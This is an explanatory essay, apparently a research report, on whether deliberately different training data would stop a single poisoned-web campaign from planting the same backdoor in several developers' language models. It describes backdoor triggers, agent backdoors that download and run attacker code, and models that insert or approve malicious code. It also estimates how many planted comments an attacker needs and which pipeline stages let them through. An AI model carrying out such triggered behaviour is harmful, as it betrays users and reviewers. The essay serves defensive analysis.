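# Would training AI models on deliberately different data keep them from sharing planted backdoors?

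## The proposal and the attack it is meant to contain

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models are vulnerable to it because developers train them largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Developers start with a crawl, a collection of web pages that a program fetches automatically by following links and site maps. A curation pipeline then turns the crawl into training data by extracting the text, filtering it by language and quality, removing duplicates and sometimes rewriting what is left. Pretraining, the first training stage, uses this very large dataset. In the later stages, together called post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions, or into an agent that runs commands and uses other software.

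Suppose someone publishes a few hundred pages built around a made-up word, "velmarind", and the pages end up in a developer's pretraining data. The finished model chats and writes code normally, but when "velmarind" appears in its input, it produces gibberish, drops a safety rule, or runs a command the attacker chose. This planted behaviour, hidden until a particular input appears, is called a backdoor, and the word is its trigger. Testers who do not know the word will probably never type it. If four other developers crawled the same pages, the word may work on their models too.

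Developers could defend against shared backdoors by deliberately making their training data different. Each would use its own crawls, different languages or a differently built curation pipeline, so that no single campaign of planted pages gets into every training set. The aim is decorrelation, meaning that the compromise of one developer's model would be weaker evidence that another's is compromised. The defence could fully achieve this and still leave each model as likely as before to carry some backdoor, as long as the models no longer tended to carry the same one.

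Training models on different crawls also addresses only attacks that poison crawled data. Attackers can instead poison post-training data, although *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI systems, notes that this generally takes an insider because most of that data comes from private sources. A dormant instruction can even enter an agent after its release, through stored memory or a plugin, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes in detail.

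### Who has proposed it

Nobody seems to have published a worked-out version of the proposal. *Foundation Model Monoculture*, an unsigned and undated web page from Delegation Risk Framework, describes the danger with a hypothetical case in which someone poisons Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and several developers train on it. Years later, one trigger works across providers that had looked diverse. In the page's account, the cause is common training data, and data sources are few because training is expensive. It mostly recommends different architectures, different providers, rule-based checks and human review. Its only advice on making data differ is that developers should not fine-tune on the outputs of a model from which they want to be independent.

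The idea that diversity protects a population is much older, but researchers have only lately begun to measure it in AI models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise a given share of a pool of models. Their attacks are adversarial inputs, which exploit weaknesses a model already has rather than backdoors planted in training. In related research on automated decisions about people, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reported that sharing training data often led separate systems to fail the same individuals and racial groups. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that diversity among models is achievable in theory but that standard training pipelines often fail to produce it without explicit intervention. This is about the closest published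 work comes to arguing for deliberately making models differ, but it concerns unintended errors, and an attacker trying to reach every model at once is a harder test.

People who write about poisoning itself mostly recommend vetting. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) accepted the proposal's premise that poison in a popular dataset can affect every system that trains on it. He recommended a repository of critical shared resources, checked for security and available from a trusted source. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) likewise recommends that organisations verify their data sources and track where data came from. Banerjee and Aarne list four approaches, none of which is diversity across developers: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and control of the deployed system.

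A trusted common repository is nearly the opposite of deliberate diversity. It should let less poison through, but any that gets through reaches every model trained on the repository. Which approach is better depends heavily on how good the vetting is, and the experiments below give some reason to doubt that filters alone can be good enough.

### Why one trigger in many models is worse than a separate trigger in each

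Organisations that do not want to rely on a single model can have another one check it. A software company might use one AI developer's agent to write code and another's model to review it. Safety researchers apply the same logic to alignment techniques and call it defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe it as a response to the fact that every technique may fail under some conditions. Extra layers help to the extent that they fail at different times.

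Suppose each of the two models has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying a backdoor. If the chances are independent, the chance that both carry one is 1 in 10,000. If a single set of planted pages is the only source of risk and always reaches both developers, the chance is 1 in 100. The second case is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail from one shared cause. Lohn recalls an example from ordinary software, the Heartbleed flaw of 2014. This bug in a free encryption library left at least 44 of the top 100 websites vulnerable when it came to light.

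Whether compromised models share a trigger matters, not just how many are compromised. If the model that writes code and the model that reviews it have backdoors with different triggers, the string that makes the first insert a malicious line does not activate the second, which reviews the line as usual and may well catch it. If they share a trigger, the same string in the same file can make the first model insert the line and the second approve it. Switching to another supplier after an incident may not help either, because the replacement model can have a backdoor with the same trigger.

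Matsuoka describes this in fleets of agents, where correlated exposure invalidates the usual assumption that failures are independent. He adds that agents with access to backups can also damage the means of recovery. The severity depends on what the software around the model permits. A chat model with no tools can only produce bad text, but an agent with cloud credentials can delete cloud resources.

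An attacker who holds ten different triggers, one for each of ten models, can present them all together. This complicates the count that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, on which ten models with a common trigger fall to one attack and ten models with separate triggers would seem to need ten. Separate triggers therefore protect best when different people hold them, or when some attempts to plant them fail. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* demonstrates that parallel poisoning can install several backdoors in one model without much loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Five unrelated campaigns on a web that everyone crawls could leave five shared triggers in every model. A diversity scheme has to reduce the number of training sets that any one campaign reaches.

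A shared trigger has one advantage for defenders, because once someone finds it in one model and publishes it, every other developer can test for it right away.

### The evidence that poisoning during pretraining works

Earlier experiments had mostly poisoned the fine-tuning data, which outsiders can seldom alter. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned the pretraining data instead, then put the models through ordinary post-training to see which attacks survived. They tested four attacks on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest, which makes a model useless on demand, persisted with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

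Developers of large models could take some comfort in percentages like these, because a tenth of a percent of a corpus of trillions of words is a lot of text to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) took most of that comfort away. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, the bigger ones on proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Including some extra runs on more or less data, and with three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in all. The simple backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

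The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is from one token to the next. They treated a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown in the text, and the successful attacks produced rises above 200.

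So the poison threshold, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a given backdoor in a given model, was between 100 and 250 for this backdoor and barely changed with model size. Adding more clean text, however varied, should not be expected to make the poison less effective. Training on different data works only if it keeps the number of poisoned documents in a developer's training set below this low threshold.

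This result is limited because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in pretrained models, before any post-training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison rate was well below the 0.001% at which Zhang and colleagues reported persistence. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter open model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Gibberish is also of little use to an attacker, and a more complicated behaviour may not be as easy to plant.

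Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with poison making up 0.1%. Clean post-training then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker-controlled server, which would let the attacker take over the machine.

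They tried two types of trigger. One was a rare string that somebody has to put in front of the agent, for instance on a web page. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name in a file path, which can turn up in the victim's own request without any further help from the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. Here a test counted as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. These are the rates at the end of post-training, for the more effective of the two poison designs that the team compared:

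| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training did almost nothing to remove the stronger backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the rate was 92.0% after the first post-training stage and 92.7% after the last. Models without poison never issued the command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger and scored as well as clean models on standard benchmarks, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the backdoor. Counting 32 tries favors the attacker, since the rate for any single try is lower, but it is defensible for a product that many people use many times a day.

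The low-dose results are much weaker and easy to over-read. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a two-hundredth of the usual dose, the 4-billion-parameter agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That ratio implies that the headline 92.7% took roughly half a million documents. The 1.4% comes from one run with one random seed, and it used the rare string. A run with twenty times as many documents gave only 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. They did not try the ordinary string at lower doses. The threshold for taking over an agent is therefore unknown, and no single attack achieved both the 250-document result for gibberish and the 92.7% for agents.

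Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add documents to the training corpus, with no access to the model's architecture, the rest of its training data, the training settings or the way the finished agent formats its conversations. An attack that depended on one developer's training setup would need a new version for each developer, and might well fail on most of them. Because this attack was not tailored to any particular setup, the same documents might work in several companies' models. That makes a shared backdoor plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since all the models came from one family and were trained on one corpus with one pipeline.

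### What nobody has demonstrated

Both experiments put the poison straight into the training set, so they show its effects but not how often it would get there in practice. Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or ends up in training at all. A page's inclusion probability is the chance that its text ends up in a given training set. Different crawls and pipelines would affect this probability, which is not zero. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2024 that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical, and Graf and colleagues found in 2026 that such content can enter realistic crawl pipelines.

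The models in these experiments are also orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, the most capable at any given time. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and the largest one made into an agent has 4 billion. In every configuration of the agent experiment, attacks succeeded more often on larger models, which is not reassuring, but the experiment covered only a small range of sizes. Developers of large models now often add a phase between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

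The evidence from real products is a single case. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that became training data for DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese developer, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. There is no known case of the same trigger working in production models from several developers. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public example of the full chain from a dormant implant to destructive action across a whole population of agents. The lack of examples is some evidence that such attacks haven't happened, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for most kinds of attack, because a backdoor is designed to stay hidden until its trigger appears.

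It is therefore reasonable to infer from small experiments that models from different developers could share a backdoor. Training on different data might prevent this, but there are three objections to the idea. Separate crawls cover the same public web, so a well-placed page may still reach every developer. Separately built pipelines can let through the same poison, because teams tend to solve the same problem in similar ways. And a developer who gives up good text to be different may end up with a less capable model.

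## How to calculate whether different data would separate the backdoors

A campaign of planted pages succeeds against a developer if enough of the pages end up in the training set to reach the poison threshold. For a group of developers there are three things to calculate:

- the chance that the campaign succeeds against all of them
- the chance that it succeeds against at least one of them
- what the attacker has to spend to succeed against all of them

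Which measure matters most depends on who is using it. A company that has one developer's model check another's will look mainly at the chance that both are compromised. A regulator who has to respond to every compromised model will look at the chance that at least one is. An estimate of the effort an attack would require is useful to both, because any probability of attack is partly a guess about how much effort attackers will make.

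A scheme can improve one of these and make another worse.

### Two developers and ten sources

A source here is anything a developer takes text from, such as a crawl, a code archive or a news collection. Suppose attackers poison each source with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and one poisoned source is enough to plant a backdoor. That last assumption is a reasonable simplification if a backdoor takes only a few hundred documents. If a developer uses ten sources, the probability that all ten are clean is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the probability that its model has a backdoor is about 0.40.

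| Sources | Either developer alone | Both | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same ten for both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ten separate ones each | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| The same one for both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One separate one each | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |

Moving from ten shared sources to ten separate ones cuts the chance that both models carry a backdoor from 0.40 to 0.16. It also raises the chance that at least one does from 0.40 to 0.64. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. For any two developers A and B,

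chance of at least one = A's risk + B's risk − chance of both.

If separating the data doesn't change each developer's own risk, it raises the chance that at least one model is compromised by as much as it lowers the chance that both are. The expected number of compromised models stays at 0.8.

Whether separation helps depends on how much worse two compromised models are than one. Suppose one does 1 unit of harm and two at once do H units. The expected harm is then A's risk + B's risk + (H − 2) × the chance that both are compromised. Separation reduces expected harm if H is above 2 and increases it if H is below 2, whatever the individual risks are. If one model reviews the other's code, H is probably well above 2. If the models are chatbots that serve different customers and never check each other, H may be close to 2, and separation would then change the expected harm very little.

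Financial regulators have a similar problem. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* explains that a bank lowers its own probability of failure by diversifying its risks, but if many banks diversify in similar ways, they are liable to fail together. A regulator who worries most about multiple failures may therefore want banks to hold different assets from the ones they would choose themselves.

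The comparison does not hold within a single firm. A bank benefits from holding many assets because gains on some offset losses on others. Clean text from one crawl does not offset poison from another, so a developer who adds sources to differ from others also adds ways for an attacker to plant a backdoor. In the table, going from ten shared sources to one cuts the chance that both models are backdoored from 0.40 to 0.05, a bigger improvement than giving each model its own ten sources. Few developers could train a good model on a single source, but a scheme to diversify data should replace shared sources with different ones rather than add to them.

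The 0.16 overstates the chance of a shared trigger because it includes cases in which unrelated attackers poisoned the two developers' sources and left different triggers. But an attacker who wants to reach every developer will deliberately target several sources, so assuming that sources are poisoned independently understates that chance.

### The chance that a planted text gets in

Attackers on the open web plant texts one at a time, and most of the texts never reach a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how many do in a paper of July 2026, using comments that outsiders can post on other people's web pages. Their method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies the chances of getting through each step:

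inclusion probability = page accepts outside text × text is captured × text survives filtering

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

That is roughly one success in 740 attempts. Text is "captured" if it is still there after a crawler saves the page and an extractor separates the readable text from the page's code. The pages came from Common Crawl and the filters from Dolma 3, an openly released pipeline. In a sample of 100 archive files from one crawl, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with a comment feature, and 84,429 of these appeared to let people post without an account.

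The researchers tested commenting on local copies of comment software, not on real sites, and checked that a posted comment was still present in both the saved page and the extracted text. The 0.034 may be too high, because a site can block automated posting in ways that its saved pages don't show. The 0.055 comes from one pipeline, and companies' own crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl's. The 0.13% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

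The formula is still useful for judging a diversity scheme, because each kind of diversity acts on a different part of it.

| Factor | Estimate | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page accepts outside text | 0.034 | Which sites the developer crawls |
| Text is captured | 0.719 | How the crawler loads pages, and which extractor the developer uses |
| Text survives filtering | 0.055 | Language and quality filters, removal of duplicates, rewriting |

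Separate crawls may help less than expected. If two developers crawl entirely different sites, but each set is an ordinary mixture of blogs, shops and news pages, about 3.4% of the pages in each set will accept outside text. The attacker has to visit different pages to reach the second developer, but each attempt is as likely to work as before. To lower the 3.4%, a developer has to choose a different kind of site, such as sites that publish only what their own editors write.

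The capture factor can depend on a single setting. Trafilatura, the extractor used to build the FineWeb dataset, keeps readers' comments by default but has an option to drop them. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) contrasts it with jusText, which concentrates on full English sentences, while Trafilatura also tries to capture lists, tables and comments. A developer who drops all comments could bring the capture factor for this route close to zero, but this would not affect pages that the attacker owns.

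The choice of language mainly affects filtering, since a language filter discards English comments from a Danish corpus. But the attacker can write in Danish, and Graf and colleagues suggest that the web of a smaller language may be easier to saturate. Rewriting pages with a language model also counts as filtering, and it almost entirely removes some kinds of poison.

Advertisements are an example of inclusion at or near zero, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites through an advertising network. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but 76% of them displayed their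 content in a sealed frame that the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% contained readable text, none of it from an advertiser.

So for this route the capture factor is practically zero with either type of crawler, and making more attempts does not help the attacker. The finding covers only advertisements that outside networks deliver automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own pages. The protection also does not depend on developers using different data, since every developer who uses either type of crawler gets it.

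This kind of calculation has had one small check against a real dataset. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed pages from a crawler trap, a tool that website owners use to feed crawlers endless machine-generated text. Their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the trap pages that Common Crawl had stored. The two crawls they searched held 36 such pages, so about one should have reached FineWeb, and they found one. This is encouraging for the method, but one page in 36 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%.

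### What larger models do with the poison

The calculation also needs a threshold, and one measured on a small model is not much use if larger models respond differently. The two sets of results on this question conflict.

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data with short exchanges claiming that one well-known company or product was better than its rival, for instance that Citroën was better than Renault. The exchanges contained no trigger. The team then measured how often the finished model preferred the favoured name. At 1.3 billion parameters, a model trained on clean data preferred it 52.5% of the time. The figure rose to 63.7% with 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, and to 71.5% with 0.1%.

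Then they put the models through instruction tuning, the early part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and answers. This removed much of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference. The models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%, which left them one to three percentage points above clean models.

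Hu and colleagues found the reverse with their command-line agents, whose backdoor worked more often in larger models even after post-training. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

Both results could be right, because the behaviours were different. An opinion about cars comes up in ordinary questions, and instruction tuning consists largely of ordinary questions and answers, so it can overwrite the opinion. A trigger never appears in clean post-training data, so that data doesn't teach the model to ignore it. The trend in the agents is therefore probably the better guide for backdoors.

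The trend is less certain than the averages suggest. At 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate with the ordinary-string trigger ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The trend reversed at a lower dose of 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string, where the 1.7-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 20.8% of prompts and the 4-billion-parameter agent on 0.8%. Each of those two figures comes from a single run, and the larger model was also trained on two and a half times as much text.

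Neither trend would do much to separate one developer from another. Leading developers all train large models and post-train them extensively, so if size weakens or strengthens a backdoor, it will tend to do so for all of them.

### Different pages, same backdoor

A second example shows why the overlap between two training sets can be a badly misleading measure of a diversity scheme.

Suppose two developers crawl the same web but use different extractors and filters, and each gets the same averages as Graf and colleagues. An attacker makes 231,000 attempts to post a text, and about 7,850 of the pages accept it. Acceptance depends on the page, so it is the same for both developers. Each developer then captures and keeps just under 4% of those 7,850 pages (0.719 × 0.055), which puts about 310 poisoned pages in each training set.

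If the two pipelines select pages independently, the chance that a page gets through both is 4% of 4%, or about 0.16%. The two training sets then share only about 12 poisoned pages, and 96% of the poison in each is missing from the other. Yet each set still contains about 310 poisoned pages, which is above a threshold of 250, so both models have the same backdoor. Random variation is unlikely to bring either count below the threshold, because it moves the count up or down by only about 17.

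The example works because a model learns what the poisoned documents have in common, so different documents can plant the same backdoor in two developers' models. In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, every poisoned document combined the trigger with its own extract of ordinary text and its own random tokens. Hu and colleagues used documents on many topics, all linking the same trigger to the same command. After the first post-training stage, their ordinary-string backdoor worked 92.0% of the time with file paths that had appeared in no poisoned document, and 92.2% of the time with paths that had.

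Independent filters do help against a campaign that is only just big enough. At about 186,000 attempts, each developer would expect 250 poisoned pages and have roughly an even chance of staying below the threshold. Both would be backdoored about half the time if their pipelines were identical, and about a quarter of the time if the pipelines were independent. But luck matters only in a narrow range, because the page-by-page differences between filters average out. The campaign will nearly always fail against both developers below about 160,000 attempts and nearly always succeed against both above about 210,000.

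The calculation so far assumes that each filter's decision about a page is independent of the others'. This overstates how well the defence works, because real filters tend to accept the same texts. Research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, produced a general formula for failures that coincide in this way.

### What it costs to reach everyone

The number of attempts needed to reach one developer is roughly

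attempts = poison threshold ÷ inclusion probability.

With a threshold of 250 and an inclusion probability of 0.13%, this gives the 186,000 above. For a group of developers, the total depends on whether one attempt can count toward the threshold for several of them.

If all the developers crawl the same web, one set of planted pages can backdoor all their models, because each page could end up in every training set. The attacker only has to keep planting pages until the developer who is hardest to reach has taken in enough. By then the other developers will have passed their thresholds, so reaching everyone takes as many pages as reaching the hardest developer alone.

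If the developers' sources are completely disjoint, no attempt counts toward more than one developer, so reaching ten similar developers would take 1.86 million attempts instead of 186,000. That is a real improvement, but separation can't raise the number for ten developers to more than ten times what the hardest one requires, because reaching the whole group never takes more attempts than reaching its members one after another.

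Differences between filters can be much larger than that. Zhang and colleagues, who studied tools that feed junk to crawlers, ran fluent text with deliberate errors through reproductions of three published pipelines. C4 kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb 13.0% and DCLM 0.1%. An attacker who wanted 250 such texts in a training set would need crawlers to pick up about 500 for C4, 1,900 for FineWeb and 250,000 for DCLM. The DCLM rate is uncertain because it rests on about one surviving text in a sample of roughly a thousand, but the gap between the filters is clearly very large.

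Suppose three developers drew on the same web but each used a different one of these pipelines. An attacker would need 250,000 texts to reach all three. The number would be the same if all three used DCLM, so it depends on the strictest pipeline and not on the variety. Variety also makes it easier to compromise at least one developer, which takes 500 texts in the mixed group and 250,000 in the uniform group. If every developer could use the strictest filter, the uniform group would do at least as well as the mixed group on all three measures for this kind of text.

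Differences between filters could raise the attacker's cost even when developers draw on the same web. A filter may be strict about one kind of text and lax about another, and if no single kind gets through them all, the attacker has to plant a different kind for each developer. The total cost then moves towards the sum of the costs of attacking each developer separately, though it cannot exceed that sum. How much an attacker gains by adapting text to a filter is uncertain. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback from the pipeline each time, but survival did not increase significantly. They tried this on only one pipeline.

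Partly separating the sources may help very little. If two developers' crawls share only a tenth of their sites, an attacker who knows which sites those are can plant everything there and reach both developers with the same effort as if the crawls were identical, provided that the shared sites have enough open pages. At the rates of Graf and colleagues, reaching a threshold of 250 takes about 6,300 pages that accept outside text. Their 100 archive files contained more than thirteen times as many pages with open comment forms. An attacker who does not know which sites are shared has to spread the attempts more widely, but needs no more effort than it would take to reach the two developers separately.

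To break the link between developers, one of them would have to exclude so much of the poisoned data that the attacker runs out of pages, money or time before reaching the threshold. The pipeline in the HalfLife estimate already keeps out 99.87% of attempts, and that is not enough. Cutting the inclusion probability by another factor of a hundred would raise the requirement to about 19 million attempts, which would give site owners and crawl operators many more chances to notice. If the probability is zero, as with the advertisements, no number of attempts is enough. A developer who excludes poisoned data this thoroughly on every open route protects the group against losing all its models at once, but doesn't protect the other developers' models.

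### Pages or words

All these attempt counts use a threshold of 250 documents, which may be much too low for comments. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500 tokens.

If the amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the 420,000 tokens. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, that would take about 6.2 million attempts, 34 times as many as before. The estimate stays at 186,000 attempts if the number of separate documents matters instead. The true number may well be in between, because a short comment can still link a trigger to a behaviour but gives the model less of the behaviour to learn from.

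The agent experiments are a reason to take the higher figure seriously. Hu and colleagues used short poisoned documents, about 200 tokens each. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering three model sizes and both types of trigger, no agent issued the malicious command after post-training. The run with 2,500 documents, which left a faint backdoor, contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the total in the gibberish experiment. But it is also harder to teach a model to issue a malicious command than to write gibberish, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to document length and how much to the behaviour.

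The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies between behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model to test backdoors that make an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. A run counted as a success if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the gibberish experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Because these backdoors were planted during fine-tuning, the 750 cannot simply replace the 250 in a calculation about web pages.

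A higher threshold makes every campaign take more effort and makes it more likely to run out of available pages or attract unwanted attention. But it increases the effort of reaching one developer and of reaching ten in the same proportion. On a shared web, reaching ten still takes the same effort as reaching one if the developers are equally hard to reach.

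## What developers' data have in common and what separate crawls would change

Most openly documented training sets for language models start from the same archive, Common Crawl. It supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that RedPajama-V2, a dataset of 30 trillion tokens, also comes entirely from Common Crawl. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work for the foundation that runs the archive, write in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are also based on Common Crawl.

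The archive grows by roughly one snapshot a month, each with two to three billion web addresses, and developers pool many snapshots. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) starts with 104 of them, from 2013 to 2024, which contain 252.6 billion documents. Filters for banned addresses, length, repetition and language then cut these to 38.7 billion, or 15% of the original number. Pooling helps an attacker, because a planted page only has to be online when one of the 104 snapshots is taken, and the archived copy remains even if the site owner later deletes the page. Pooling also makes developers' data more alike, since any two who pool ten years of snapshots start with much the same text.

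Other shared sources are far smaller. Wikipedia, for example, supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But if a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, a source that small could still carry one into every model trained on it.

### What the closed developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers who release a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). These summaries are now the best public evidence about closed developers' training data.

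OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and one OpenAI crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic also names Common Crawl and no other dataset, according to *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation by AIAL, a research group that grades such summaries. Anthropic has its own crawler, ClaudeBot. By their own accounts, then, two leading developers share at least one source, but neither discloses how much of its training data came from it.

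Google's data may differ more. Haynes, a consultant, quotes a US court document that says Google pretrains its Gemini models on the Google Common Corpus, its own collection of scraped web pages. She adds that some of Google's training data comes from Common Crawl. In its summary for the Gemma 4 models, Google describes the sites it crawls only as educational, government, legal and research websites. OpenAI lists similar types of sites, and adds patents, document-hosting services and community sites. Two developers whose data fit these descriptions could share almost all of their pages or hardly any.

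Even less is public about the other sources that developers probably share. OpenAI mentions source code and scientific material among its smaller public datasets but doesn't name the datasets. It also obtained private data from unnamed third parties, and Anthropic buys datasets as well. Two developers could buy the same collection from one vendor without knowing it. Some may not know where all their own data came from. NVIDIA names its own crawler, nvidiabot, but lists the identifiers of additional third-party crawlers as "unknown". Developers also share base models and text written by AI models. OpenAI, for example, discloses that it generates some of its training data with third-party models.

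Nobody can calculate from these summaries how much developers' training data overlaps. Under the official template, developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. The template has three size bands for text, and the top one covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers have to state whether they used a kind of source but not how much of it, and that no outsider checks the answers.

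The template asks developers for the most relevant domain names they crawled. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named specific websites and that most didn't say which Common Crawl snapshots they used. AIAL's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one. GPT-6 Astra's summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary for Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, has an A and an A+.

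Developers who wanted to train on deliberately different data could have a trusted third party compare their datasets privately. Everyone else can measure overlap only between openly released datasets.

### How to measure overlap

The easiest measure is the share of websites that appear in both training sets. It can mislead badly, because it gives a site that supplied one page the same weight as a site that supplied a million. Counting shared documents and weighting them by length corrects this:

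overlap of A with B = tokens in A's documents that B also has ÷ all tokens in A.

The text that two datasets share can be a large fraction of one and a small fraction of the other. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes the building of a Tamil language model, reports that 58% of the Tamil text in C4 belongs to groups of near-copies that also include text from CulturaX, another multilingual dataset. Only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text has such a match in C4. The amount of matching text is presumably about the same in both datasets, so CulturaX would hold roughly eight times as much Tamil. A developer using CulturaX might conclude from the 7% that its Tamil data was nearly independent of a C4 user's, even though the C4 user would share more than half of their Tamil text with it.

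Measures that compare web addresses also miss text that appears in several places. If a news agency sells a story to 40 newspapers, and developer A crawls 20 of their sites while developer B crawls the other 20, both train on the story even though their crawls share no addresses. Press releases spread in the same way. Separate crawls therefore give little protection against text that publishers copy from one another, and only a search for near-copies would reveal the overlap.

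Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, did such a search on public datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They cut each document into overlapping strings of five characters and compared the resulting sets:

similarity = strings in both documents ÷ strings in either document.

Two documents counted as near-copies if their estimated similarity was at least 0.8. Keeping one document from each group of near-copies reduced the Arabic text by 41%, from 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion. The Turkish text shrank by 45% and the Hindi text by 42%. The table shows the share of documents that remained in six of the Arabic datasets.

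| Arabic dataset | Documents left after removing near-copies |
| --- | --- |
| FinePDFs | 98.5% |
| ArabicWeb24 | 93.8% |
| CulturaX | 65.0% |
| C4 | 59.8% |
| FineWeb-2 | 56.0% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 53.1% |

These percentages are a rough guide to how distinctive each dataset is. The procedure kept the first copy it reached, so datasets processed earlier retained text they shared with later ones.

Whole-document comparison misses passages shared by documents that otherwise differ. *Agaram 2.5B* also compared single sentences, using samples from eight collections that store text sentence by sentence. Depending on the collection, 29% to 83% of the sampled text was already in its document-level crawls, and the share was above 60% in all but one.

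Two training sets that overlap little can still give models the same backdoor, as in the earlier example of two pipelines. For a campaign that posts on other people's sites, counting the sites in both training sets that let outsiders post would be more useful than measuring overall overlap. Near-copies are easier for a defender to handle, because a developer who removes them keeps one copy of a syndicated text instead of 20, and one copy is far below any threshold measured so far.

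### Why separate crawlers find the same sites

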